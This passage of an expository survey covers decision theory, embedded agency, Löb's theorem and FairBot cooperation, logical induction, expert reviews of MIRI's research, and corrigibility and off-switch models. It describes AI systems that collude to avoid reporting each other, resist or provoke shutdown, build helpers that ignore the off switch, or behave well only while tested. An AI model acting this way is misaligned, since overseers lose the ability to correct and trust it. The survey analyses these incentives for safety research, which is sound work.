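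Schwarz warns that treating hypothetical cases the way mathematicians treat false suppositions could give absurd results. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. On that approach, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, and it would also contain $1,000,000 and a round square. MacAskill adds that if 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336, the laws of physics would presumably break down, and there would be no boxes or money.

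A second problem concerns probability. An agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood will presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. The agent is then certain of both the supposition and the arithmetic that contradicts it. Its degrees of belief therefore violate the laws of probability, and the expected utilities that FDT calculates from them may be meaningless.

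Schwarz's third worry is about how much else changes when we suppose that FDT returns a different answer to a problem. "FDT returns this answer to this problem" is a claim about every time and place, unlike "I took this box today". If FDT's answers to other problems change too, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

These difficulties also affect FDT's theoretical support. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT satisfies a representation theorem of James Joyce's, which is related to von Neumann and Morgenstern's but covers beliefs as well as preferences. Schwarz doubts this, because Joyce's theorem assumes that when you suppose an act, your beliefs remain coherent and you become certain that the act takes place. In the blackmail case, if you suppose that FDT's answer is "refuse", you should conclude that you will probably never receive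 a threat and so never refuse one, which conflicts with the second assumption. If Schwarz is right, FDT could still be correct, but it lacks a formal justification that its rivals have and depends more on verdicts about cases.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Kocurek argues that the problem of counterpossibles arises less often than both sides assume. He distinguishes two ways of understanding "my algorithm". The number of planets could have been nine, because there could have been another planet, but eight could not have been nine. Similarly, "my algorithm could have returned something else" is impossible if "my algorithm" refers to the particular function you actually use, but possible if it means whatever function you might have used. People don't know which function describes their decisions, so the second reading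 suits them, and Kocurek thinks it is probably enough to give FDT's usual verdicts. An artificial agent, however, may know its own code and be certain that it would still run this code whatever the code returned, in which case it does need counterpossibles.

The second reading works well for a predictor who has studied you, because if you had used a different algorithm, the predictor would have studied that one instead. It also works for copies made from you. It works less well for Yudkowsky and Soares's example of two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, neither of which was copied from the other. A program that strangers wrote independently would have stayed the same if yours had been different. FDT's most distinctive claim, that you should also take account of strangers who happen to compute the same function, still seems to need the impossible supposition.

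Kocurek also thinks the problem is solvable for agents that do need counterpossibles. When an agent supposes something contradictory, it may be using words like "not" and "and" in an unusual way. If we describe the agent in our own language, where these words have their ordinary meanings, its probabilities can still obey the usual laws. For example, it can be certain of "A and not-A" in its own sense of "not" while giving no probability to a contradiction in ours. The agent judges a counterpossible by exploring other ways to interpret the terms. This answers Schwarz's worry about coherence, but it doesn't determine which interpretations are reasonable, which Kocurek acknowledges depends on context.

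*Operationalizing FDT* discusses what "do" should mean when the diagram contains logical connections. In its example, Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying in the desert, and a driver who can tell whether you are lying will take you to town if you are going to pay on arrival. The rescue is worth 1,000 to you and the payment costs 1, so you get 999 if your algorithm returns "pay" and nothing otherwise. Now suppose you have reached town. In CDT you never observe anything downstream of your choice, because it lies in the future. Here you have observed your arrival, which is downstream of whether your algorithm pays. For you to pay, the "do" operation must first erase that observation.

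The post then suggests inferring the diagram from the agent's uncertainty about mathematics. Before an agent has worked out two facts, learning one may change how likely it thinks the other is, and these patterns can indicate which facts depend on which. The probabilities could come from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. One step still relies on the designer's intuition, so the procedure cannot yet be programmed. But it turns a vague question about impossible worlds into a question about what an agent with limited time should believe.

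Demski argues that other theories face the problem too. If the universe runs on mathematical laws, it may also be mathematically impossible for you to take the other box, and CDT must then say how to suppose that you do. *Decision and foreknowledge*, a defence of CDT, similarly claims that some alleged counterexamples to CDT are really problems for our theories of what it is to suppose something. But for most purposes, CDT can rely on well-developed methods for working out causes from observation and experiment. Nobody has comparable methods for logical dependence, and Demski admits that this difficulty would be damning if some other approach could avoid it.

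### Different questions, or different answers?

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are partly addressing different questions. Philosophers distinguish what makes an act right from the method people should use to decide. In chess, you win by checkmating your opponent, but you play better if you follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing out your queen too early. CDT and EDT are ways to assess acts, but when Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of FDT get rich, they seem to be assessing a method. MacAskill proposes a "global" CDT, which evaluates everything, including characters and rules as well as acts, by its effects. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

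This distinction helps explain the dispute. Both sides can agree on the facts about the 10,000 payers, the 10,000 refusers, and the one refuser who loses $1,000,000, but they disagree about which of these facts bear on what that refuser should do. The distinction also matches Thornley's distinction between normative and constructive decision theory.

But FDT's supporters don't accept that they are only discussing design. Levinstein and Soares state that FDT tells agents which actions to perform, not which algorithm to have. Demski holds that the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best actions, so a good disposition can't require a bad act. Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange to call a theory of rationality correct if you would have to hide the textbook from your daughter for her own good. MacAskill doesn't find this strange, because learning that utilitarianism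 is true could make someone worse at promoting happiness.

The disagreement also returns when we ask only how to design an agent. Suppose an engineer who follows CDT is building a robot to face Newcomb's problem. If the predictor will inspect the finished robot before filling the boxes, then building a one-boxer causes box B to be full, so the engineer builds a one-boxer. Now suppose the predictor filled the boxes last week, after working out how the engineer would reason about the design. Nothing the engineer does now can affect box B, so CDT favours a robot that takes both boxes. An engineer who follows FDT would build a one-boxer in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly observe that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would abandon CDT for future problems but keep using it for any already under way.

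So the diagnosis is partly right. A designer can adopt much of what FDT recommends without believing the theory when people make their predictions after the machine exists, as they probably do in most of the cases that matter commercially. But refusing blackmail only helps if blackmailers know that the system refuses, and a system that acts as if somebody has predicted it when nobody has will suffer large losses for no benefit. MacAskill expects the best decision procedure for an AI to be messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on the AI's environment and computing power.

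### What the cases can settle

Working through a case shows what a theory implies, and sometimes that it is incomplete. For example, nobody could say what FDT requires of someone who has reached town without first deciding whether to erase that observation. Cases can also show that a person's judgements are inconsistent. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with the rescue in place of the $1,000,000 and the payment in place of the $1,000. Yet according to Yudkowsky and Soares, many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. They infer that intuitions about such cases depend too much on how the story is told. But people may also think they owe the driver something. If they value keeping faith with the driver, the two cases are different problems for them.

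Getting from a collection of verdicts to a correct theory is harder. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues that Newcomb's problem supports CDT and Ahmed's cases support EDT, and proposes a new theory to fit both. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem against CDT. Schwarz knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong. The 2022 commenter compared hypothetical cases to the tests programmers run on new code, and claimed that FDT passes all of them. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that by Schwarz's own standard FDT fails every test in the post.

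A designer cannot learn from a hypothetical case how often anything like it will happen. Schwarz would accept an agent that loses money in Newcomb's problem because, in a world like ours, the problem practically never comes up. That may be true for people, but for software it depends on how many copies of a program will deal with one another and how well others can predict what the program will do. We can find this out only by studying the software.

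## Proofs about agents that reason about themselves

Newcomb's problem is difficult because the agent's own reasoning helps determine the outcome. Most formal models avoid this by placing the agent outside the world it acts on. In the 2010s, researchers at MIRI and elsewhere tried to model agents that are part of their world and can reason about their own code. They used mostly mathematical logic and proved some surprising theorems. Experts still disagree about whether these theorems help with real AI systems.

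### An agent outside its world

The best-known model of an ideal learning agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. It doesn't know what the environment is like, so it considers every computer program that would have produced everything it has observed so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

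Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets eight times the weight, so its probability is 8/9. AIXI has one action remaining and can press a left or a right button. The left button yields a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct, the right button yields 5 if the longer one is correct, and otherwise each yields nothing. The expected reward is 8/9 × 1 ≈ 0.89 for left and 1/9 × 5 ≈ 0.56 for right, so AIXI presses left.

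Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the agent is computationally more powerful than the environments it reasons about. None of its hypotheses can therefore include AIXI, so it can't consider the possibility that its thinking happens in a machine that somebody might unplug.

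A coffee robot is itself an object in the kitchen. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents embedded, and describe four overlapping problems they face. The robot has to choose the best action, but it will take only one, and it is unclear what would have happened if it had taken another. It has to learn about a world that is bigger than its memory, so it can't store even one complete hypothesis, whereas standard Bayesian learning starts with many and rules some out. If it improves itself or builds a successor, it has to make sure that the more intelligent system will keep the robot's original goals. It also has to make sure that its own parts don't work against its goals. If a robot that wants to save the world sets up a subsystem just to make money, the subsystem might produce plans that destroy the world in order to make more.

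A system can be hard to separate from its surroundings in practice too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an evolutionary algorithm, run on real hardware, that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein argue that people who can't define the best decision even in theory are probably not ready to write software that looks for it in practice. Much of the research in this area starts from that belief.

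### Two programs that prove they will cooperate

Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code before it chooses. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. No opponent could exploit it, but it would defect against a program that differed from it only by a single space.

A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can prove things about programs and about what PA itself can prove. As long as PA proves only true statements about programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

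Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □φ means "PA can prove φ".

Löb's theorem: if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The condition looks harmless, since surely anything that PA can prove is true. But PA can establish this about a particular sentence only if it can prove the sentence itself. The proof uses a self-referring sentence of the kind Gödel invented:

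1. Let L be a sentence that PA proves to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".
2. Suppose L is provable. Then PA proves "if L is provable, then φ". A computer can check a proof of L mechanically, so PA also proves "L is provable". It therefore proves φ.
3. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if L is provable, then φ is provable".
4. We assumed that PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Combined with step 3, this means that PA proves "if L is provable, then φ".
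5. By step 1, that is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. It follows that PA also proves "L is provable" and, by step 4, φ.

Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves φ, then it also proves that each FairBot's opponent cooperates. Each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. This argument uses only facts about how the two programs work that PA can verify, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, and both FairBots cooperate. The two programs don't have to be copies, because the argument doesn't depend on their having the same code.

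Critch, Dennis and Russell, in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), study a program that seems kinder but does worse. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it both defect, though you might expect them to find no such proof and cooperate. To see why, let φ be "both defect". If φ is provable, both programs find the proof and defect, so φ is true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of φ, which both programs find, so they defect.

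FairBot as described might search forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that stop after checking all proofs of up to k symbols still cooperate, provided k is large enough. Nobody knows how large k must be for a standard proof system. Levine lists this as an open problem, because without a figure we can't tell whether any real computer could complete the search. Levine also mentions an alternative that needs no proofs, in which a program runs its opponent's code to see what the opponent does. The program occasionally acts without running that code, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

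*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) writes out the theory of bounded programs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It also settles an open question about what happens when a bounded FairBot meets the seemingly kinder program. This work removes any doubt about the logic, but it doesn't show that people would choose to use FairBot. If both players submit FairBot, neither could gain by switching to another program, but the same is true if both submit a program that always defects.

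Developers don't always want AI systems to cooperate with each other. Suppose a developer has two systems check each other's work, and each would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, though both would be better off if neither reported. Staying silent is then cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, which the developer would call collusion. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs with only partial information about their opponents, given as probabilities over the programs they might face. In their experiments, more information allowed more cooperation, and cooperative programs also did better under simulated selection. Developers who want AI systems to police each other may therefore want to limit what the systems can learn about one another.

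Duclaux and colleagues mention reports that some AI agents in the recent Hugging Face incidents ended their own runs to get information for others. This looks like cooperation against self-interest, which the agents might have picked up from their training or instructions. The FairBot theorem is no evidence that they reasoned as FairBot does.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to make an absurd choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and looks for proofs about what it would get. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so leads to more money than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10.

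Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent's proof system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so an agent that searches long enough will take the $5.

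The agent makes no logical error. It takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would bring it nothing, and this is true only because it takes the $5. More thinking won't help, and neither will experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never finds out what it would have got. The last section described the search for the better account of impossible suppositions that functional decision theory needs. This example shows that an agent that knows enough about itself can need such an account even without predictors or copies.

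Most programs avoid the problem because they don't reason about their own code. A chess program, for example, compares its possible moves without first proving which one it will make. The problem would matter for a system that could predict its own decision and then interpreted "if" in its plans as logicians do.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI will hand over its work to a faster successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor also uses PA, and will act only when it has proved that an action is safe. The first AI would naturally reason that whatever PA proves is true, so the successor's actions will be safe.

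The AI can't prove the second of these claims. It would need to prove □φ → φ for statements φ that it hasn't proved, since the point of a faster successor is to find proofs that the first AI can't. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only if PA also proves φ. So the AI can't approve the successor's proofs in advance, and would have to find each of them itself. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

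The AI could start with stronger axioms that include the claim that everything PA proves is true, and build a successor that uses plain PA. But the successor can't trust another system that uses PA. An AI that starts with five layers of such axioms can have a line of five successors, each with one layer fewer than the one before.

An anonymous reviewer proposed a solution along these lines in 2016, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked experts to assess MIRI's research. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that extra layers help in a sense but treat only a symptom. MIRI wanted to understand why the best available models of reasoning break down when a reasoner thinks about itself, and didn't plan to run an AI that reasons by proving theorems in arithmetic.

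Another reviewer doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice, because an AI that reasons with probabilities could judge its own reliability on the same kind of evidence people use. Soares largely agreed, and remarked that humans "manage to more-or-less trust themselves most of the time". MIRI aimed to formalize this observation mathematically.

### Probabilities for mathematical claims

Standard probability theory doesn't help much with this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. The rules of arithmetic determine every digit of π, so if you are certain of those rules, you must give "the trillionth digit of π is 7" a probability of 1 or 0, even if you have no idea which is correct. In general, the theory requires certainty about every logical truth. Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the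 digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and they disagree about whether to accept it. A common defence is that it applies only to ideally rational people. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that this defence fails whatever "ideally rational" means. But *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* argues that our everyday judgements about who is being rational are compatible with the requirement, and even give us a reason to accept it. Someone designing a machine can leave this dispute open, but still needs to know what the machine should believe, since it won't be logically omniscient.

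Simply dropping the rules doesn't work. Soares points out that you could then give a claim and its negation unrelated probabilities, which wouldn't help you reason about either. *Logical Induction* (2016), by researchers at MIRI, proposes a weaker standard. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a stock market. Each mathematical claim has a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every share, and anyone can buy or sell at that price. The price is the reasoner's probability for the claim, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction keeps proving more claims.

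The logical induction criterion roughly requires that no efficient trader that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits in this market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the reasoner prices a claim and its negation at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20. Exactly one of the two is true, so the trader will owe $1 and is certain to gain 20 cents. If the reasoner makes the same mistake about a new claim every day, the trader's profit grows without limit, which violates the criterion. So the reasoner must eventually stop making this mistake.

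The same reasoning applies to patterns. Suppose the reasoner considers a long series of very remote digits of π and charges 30 cents for each claim that a digit is 7. If about one in ten of these claims turns out to be true, traders can profit by selling them. If no efficient trader can predict the digits better than that frequency does, the prices must settle near 10 cents. If an efficient trader can compute the digits in time, the prices must approach $1 for the true claims and nothing for the false ones.

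*Logical Induction* also shows that a computer program can meet the criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The program combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and each day sets prices at which the supertrader would not trade. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many further properties from this criterion. For example, a logical inductor learns to predict facts before the process of deduction proves them. It also comes to trust its own reasoning, which offers a probabilistic answer to the Löbian obstacle.

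These guarantees concern the long run. If the reasoner makes the 20-cent mistake on each of the first million days and then stops, the trader gains $200,000. The reasoner can still satisfy the criterion because this profit is limited. The criterion sets no deadline for the price of a particular claim to become sensible, so a developer couldn't use it to certify that an AI's beliefs are reliable on the day of its release.

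The criterion resembles the money-pump arguments for the preference axioms, but it is weaker. According to traditional arguments of this kind, any beliefs that would lead to a sure loss are irrational. A logical inductor may suffer sure losses, as long as no efficient trader can keep inflicting them. Unlike logical omniscience, this standard is one that a computer can meet in principle.

The program may not be worth running. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers complained that an earlier MIRI algorithm would take exponential time because it lists all possible proofs. Soares replied that existing ideals of learning weren't computable at all, so even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress. Another reviewer questioned the connection to safety, arguing that a predictor that eventually finds every pattern is powerful, but one that misses some could be perfectly safe if its uncertainty is well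 calibrated.

### What the experts concluded

Open Philanthropy's review was unusually thorough. MIRI submitted five recent results, four about logical uncertainty and one about systems that reason about computations like their own. Open Philanthropy consulted four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight academics. Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme.

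The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the notable exception of one paper about proof software that can reason about its own proofs. Open Philanthropy compared the work as a whole to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000. MIRI (2016) said the criticisms were generally reasonable and that it had mostly expected them. The reviews didn't fully cover logical induction, which MIRI hadn't yet written up and had presented only to Dewey and Christiano. Open Philanthropy (2017) later gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years.

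The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are large neural networks, which makes the reviewers' main doubt more serious, even though logical induction was a bigger achievement than the papers they read.

Dewey explained the doubts in more detail in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Dewey estimated that mature versions of MIRI's theories of reasoning and choice would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research, and about a 10 per cent chance given the alternatives. The main alternative was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning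 had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Dewey thought that if the approach were promising, some early results should already apply to existing systems.

Dewey also considered whether AI researchers were ignoring MIRI for social reasons. Dewey thought philosophers were, and was fairly sure they had overlooked a significant advance in MIRI's decision theory. But the AI reviewers had described MIRI's papers accurately and praised the one they found impressive, so Dewey thought their lack of enthusiasm was mostly about the research.

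Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and that the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon provided better examples of useful theory. He also argued that seemingly small design decisions can cause trouble for decades. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark where a piece of text ends instead of storing its length, and programmers have been fixing the resulting security holes ever since. A good theory of reasoning might help AI designers avoid a similar mistake, which is a reason to want one, but this doesn't show that logic will provide it.

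### Is there a simple theory of rationality?

Some of the disagreement is about what kind of thing rationality is. Physicists can define momentum in one equation and prove theorems about it. Biologists rely just as much on evolutionary fitness, but no one can write an equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. It makes sense to look for a simple mathematical theory of rationality if rationality is like momentum, but such a theory will probably leave out most of what matters if rationality is like fitness.

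Defenders of MIRI's research have answered that it doesn't require rationality to be as precise a concept as momentum. They argue that the theory of evolution is useful to biologists even though fitness is a messy concept, and that a similar theory of agents would be worth having. Sceptics reply that engineers can build only on concepts that give precise predictions, and that a rough understanding of rationality may come too late to affect real AI.

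The argument resumed when Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compared the field to the early theory of computation, in which Alan Turing and others worked out what computers can and can't do largely without experiments. Altair found it hard to see how experiments would be relevant, since powerful artificial agents don't exist yet. An anonymous critic replied that humans exist, as do AI models that anyone can test easily, and that we have little reason to trust a theory of agents about future AI if it explains nothing about either. The critic added that people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Another commenter answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that much scientific progress has come from ideas developed through thought experiments and mathematics, including Einstein's and Turing's.

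Both are right about the history, but Einstein's theory made predictions that astronomers could check, and Turing's definition of a computer fits the machines people later built. An equally good theory of agents would have to fit some systems we can examine. A useful first step, suggested by Altair's critic, is to find out in which respects people and AI models behave like agents and in which they don't. A later section describes attempts to do this.

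Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, was once a sceptic. In a comment that Altair's critic quotes, Ngo accepts that astronomers were right to look for simple laws of planetary motion, but doubts that the same approach would help sociologists find out what makes people happy. Ngo has since become more hopeful. In *What just happened?*, from August 2026, Ngo grants that AI has come close to human-level generality without any fundamentally new insight into intelligence, as Christiano had thought possible. But Ngo thinks both sides were wrong to assume that a theory of agents would mainly help people build an AI from scratch. It might instead help them align neural networks that others built without understanding them. This makes the case for the research less dependent on how AI develops, though Ngo offers it as a hope and has no results yet.

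### From ideal reasoners to neural networks

The FairBot theorem applies to any program that searches for proofs and acts on them as FairBot does. A trained neural network doesn't work like this, so the theorem can't be used to predict what two chatbots will do in a prisoner's dilemma. But it does show that some programs can safely cooperate in a single game without being copies of each other.

To use FairBot against a neural network, we would need proofs about the network's behaviour. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought we probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems we build, and Soares agreed. If they are right, a FairBot that meets a network will find no proof and so defect, even if the network would have cooperated. The kind of partial information that Duclaux and colleagues study is a more realistic basis for dealings between networks.

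Soares argued that if a method fails even in its ideal form, rules of thumb that approximate it will probably fail too. Impossibility theorems about ideal theorem provers are therefore a fair warning to anyone who designs an AI to approximate one. But the Löbian obstacle arises for a system that accepts only what it can prove, and a network can rely on a successor's track record instead. This has its own risks, since a successor may behave well only while it is being tested.

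Developers could also combine a network with a proof checker. Suppose a company lets a network rewrite its own software only when the checker has verified a proof that the new version is safe. The theorems then apply to the checker, whatever happens inside the network. If the new version may also replace the checker with one that uses the same axioms, the Löbian obstacle returns, because those axioms can't prove that everything the new checker accepts is true. The company could avoid this by never letting the network change the checker, but it would still have to define "safe" mathematically.

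## Simple models of whether an AI will accept being switched off

The reasoners in the last section search for proofs, often with no limit on time. Researchers have also studied much smaller models, in which an agent makes one or two decisions and somebody may switch it off. The coffee robot from the first section is an example. Its job was worth 10, so it had a reason to meddle with its off switch unless shutdown was also worth exactly 10. Since 2015, several researchers have looked for a design that doesn't depend on this coincidence.

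### Five conditions for a shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. A corrigible AI would at least tolerate their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and would not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as an off switch broke, the AI would repair it or at least report the fault. It would also preserve its makers' ability to correct it as it rewrote itself or built new systems.

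To make progress, they narrowed this down to a single button. The agent acts once, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions. The normal one is their first attempt to describe the job, and may contain mistakes. The other rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function that meets five conditions:

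1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises the normal utility function.

An obvious method is to use the normal utility function if nobody presses the button and the shutdown function if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the coffee robot's problem then returns. The agent will give something up to prevent a press if shutdown is worth too little, or to cause one if it is worth too much. Setting the value too high could be very dangerous, because an agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it.

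The programmers could try to make shutdown and carrying on equally valuable to the agent, but the value of carrying on changes as the agent works. For example, an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown.

Programmers could also add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues think this is the wrong approach, and compare it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They argue that an agent that still gains from misleading people will look for ways to do so that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover.

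### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Their most promising candidate was utility indifference, an idea from one of the paper's co-authors, Stuart Armstrong. If someone presses the button, the agent gets its shutdown utility plus a correction, which depends on the agent's first action:

correction = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does)

Suppose the coffee robot expects a utility of 10 from carrying on. After a press, its shutdown utility is 1 if it switches off and 0 if it doesn't. The correction is 10 − 1 = 9, so after a press the robot gets 1 + 9 = 10 from switching off and 0 + 9 = 9 from refusing, and it switches off. Before a press, it expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to influence the button. If it comes to expect 20 from carrying on, the correction rises to 19 and the robot is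 still indifferent to whether the button is pressed.

This meets conditions 1 and 5 but fails condition 4. Suppose the robot could build a helper that ignores the button. The helper would speed up the job, raising its value to 10.1. But the helper would also keep running after a press, which the shutdown function scores at −1,000. The correction then becomes 10.1 + 1,000 = 1,010.1, so the robot expects 10.1 whether or not the button is pressed, and it builds the helper. The correction makes the robot indifferent to any damage that follows a press as well as to the press itself.

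The design also creates a strange incentive to press the button after bad luck. In an example from the paper, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches the coin. It could instead build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected normal utility without a press would be 10, and the correction would ensure that the agent also got 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm. It acts as if committing to press the button after tails could stop the coin from landing tails, and critics of evidential decision theory object to this kind of reasoning.

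Soares and colleagues thought that a more causal way of calculating the correction might solve the coin problem. The helper problem looked harder to them, because conditions 4 and 5 conflict. An agent has to divert time and effort from its job to keep its helpers under control, and it is unclear how much it should divert. *Corrigibility* therefore ends with the problem unsolved. A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presented a way to convert any goal into one that meets conditions 1, 2, 3 and 5, with an extension for condition 4.

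### The off-switch game

In utility indifference, the agent learns nothing from a press of the off switch about whether it was doing the right thing. This information is central to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. The robot has an action in mind. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

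Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. For now, suppose also that the human knows which is true and decides accordingly.

| Move | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

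Deferring is best because the human blocks the action only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the other moves, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even if the robot were 99% sure that the action is good, acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9.

The result depends on a connection between the human's decision and the value of the action. If lightning hit the switch half the time, whatever the robot was planning, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth only half of 2, so the robot would do better to act at once.

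Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4, which is also the chance that the action is bad. More generally, when a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of its plan won't defer to someone who errs more than 5 per cent of the time. But if a bad action would lose 100 instead of 10, the same robot would defer to anyone who errs less than about 34 per cent of the time.

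Sometimes a robot should refuse to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But this example also shows that the robot's deference depends on its opinion of the human.

Making a robot as uncertain as possible is a poor way to secure deference, because the robot then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the paper's calculations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the human, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

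Later papers relax some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs the robot might have and to other kinds of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes humans who can't compare the options, as Maya couldn't compare her two careers. It also objects that the robot in the original game never learns what the human prefers, and adds a stage in which it does.

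### Why a robot might not ask

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) questions whether uncertainty about our preferences would reliably make AI defer to us. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their result to a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. Good showed that free information can never make an agent expect to do worse, provided that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly. Neth doubts that AI agents will meet these conditions.

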